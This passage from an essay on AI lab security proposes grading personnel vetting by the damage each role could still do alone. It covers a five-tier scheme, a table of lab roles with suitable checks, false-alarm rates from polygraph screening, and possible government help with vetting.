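Some people will always have access that a lab can't limit, so it makes sense to vet people by what they could still do alone after every other control is in place. Job titles are a poor guide to this, because a junior administrator may be able to do more damage than a vice-president.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers. The lowest requires basic checks and a standard confidentiality agreement. At the top two, investigators interview the employee and referees and verify what they say. Monitoring also becomes more intensive, and the obligations can continue after the person leaves. Only the highest tier may enter the most protected areas without an escort. The table applies this idea to typical jobs at a lab.

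| Role | What the lab can limit | What remains | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most researchers and engineers | Reach, through compartments and narrow interfaces | Knowledge of their own project | Identity, work history and foreign ties relevant to the job |
| Research directors | Copying of files and weights | Knowledge of many projects | The same, repeated, with interviews |
| Approvers of weight transfers | Acting alone | Collusion or coercion | Verified interviews, regular rechecks and rotation |
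| Administrators and security staff | Duration of access, and control over their own logs | The ability to weaken the controls | The strictest, with outsiders reviewing their actions |
| Overseers | Copying | Sight of every compartment | The strictest, by someone management doesn't control |

The table omits executives because a chief executive doesn't need to be able to copy the weights. Removing that ability is better than vetting the executives who have it. Any who keep it belong in the strictest grade, whatever their seniority. Bunn and Sagan mention John Deutch, who handled highly classified information on an insecure computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA.

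Grading also makes false alarms manageable. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, the more sensitive setting wrongly flags 16% of loyal people. A check with that error rate would flag about 320 of 2,000 employees but only about three of 20, and a lab can investigate three people properly and privately. A spy among the 20 may still pass, so the lab has to keep all 20 people's access as narrow as their work allows.

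*AI Security Priorities* also seems to put the controls first. It lists vetting for sensitive AI work as a priority, but not among its ten most important, which include two kinds of protective hardware for model weights. Some of the people who wrote it sell security services to labs, though not background checks.

The strictest grade is also where a private company most needs help with vetting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have, so a lab may hire someone whom an intelligence agency already suspects. According to Just Security, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies could work with AI companies. A lab that has limited its strictest grade to a few dozen people could ask for that help without giving the government information on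 all its employees.
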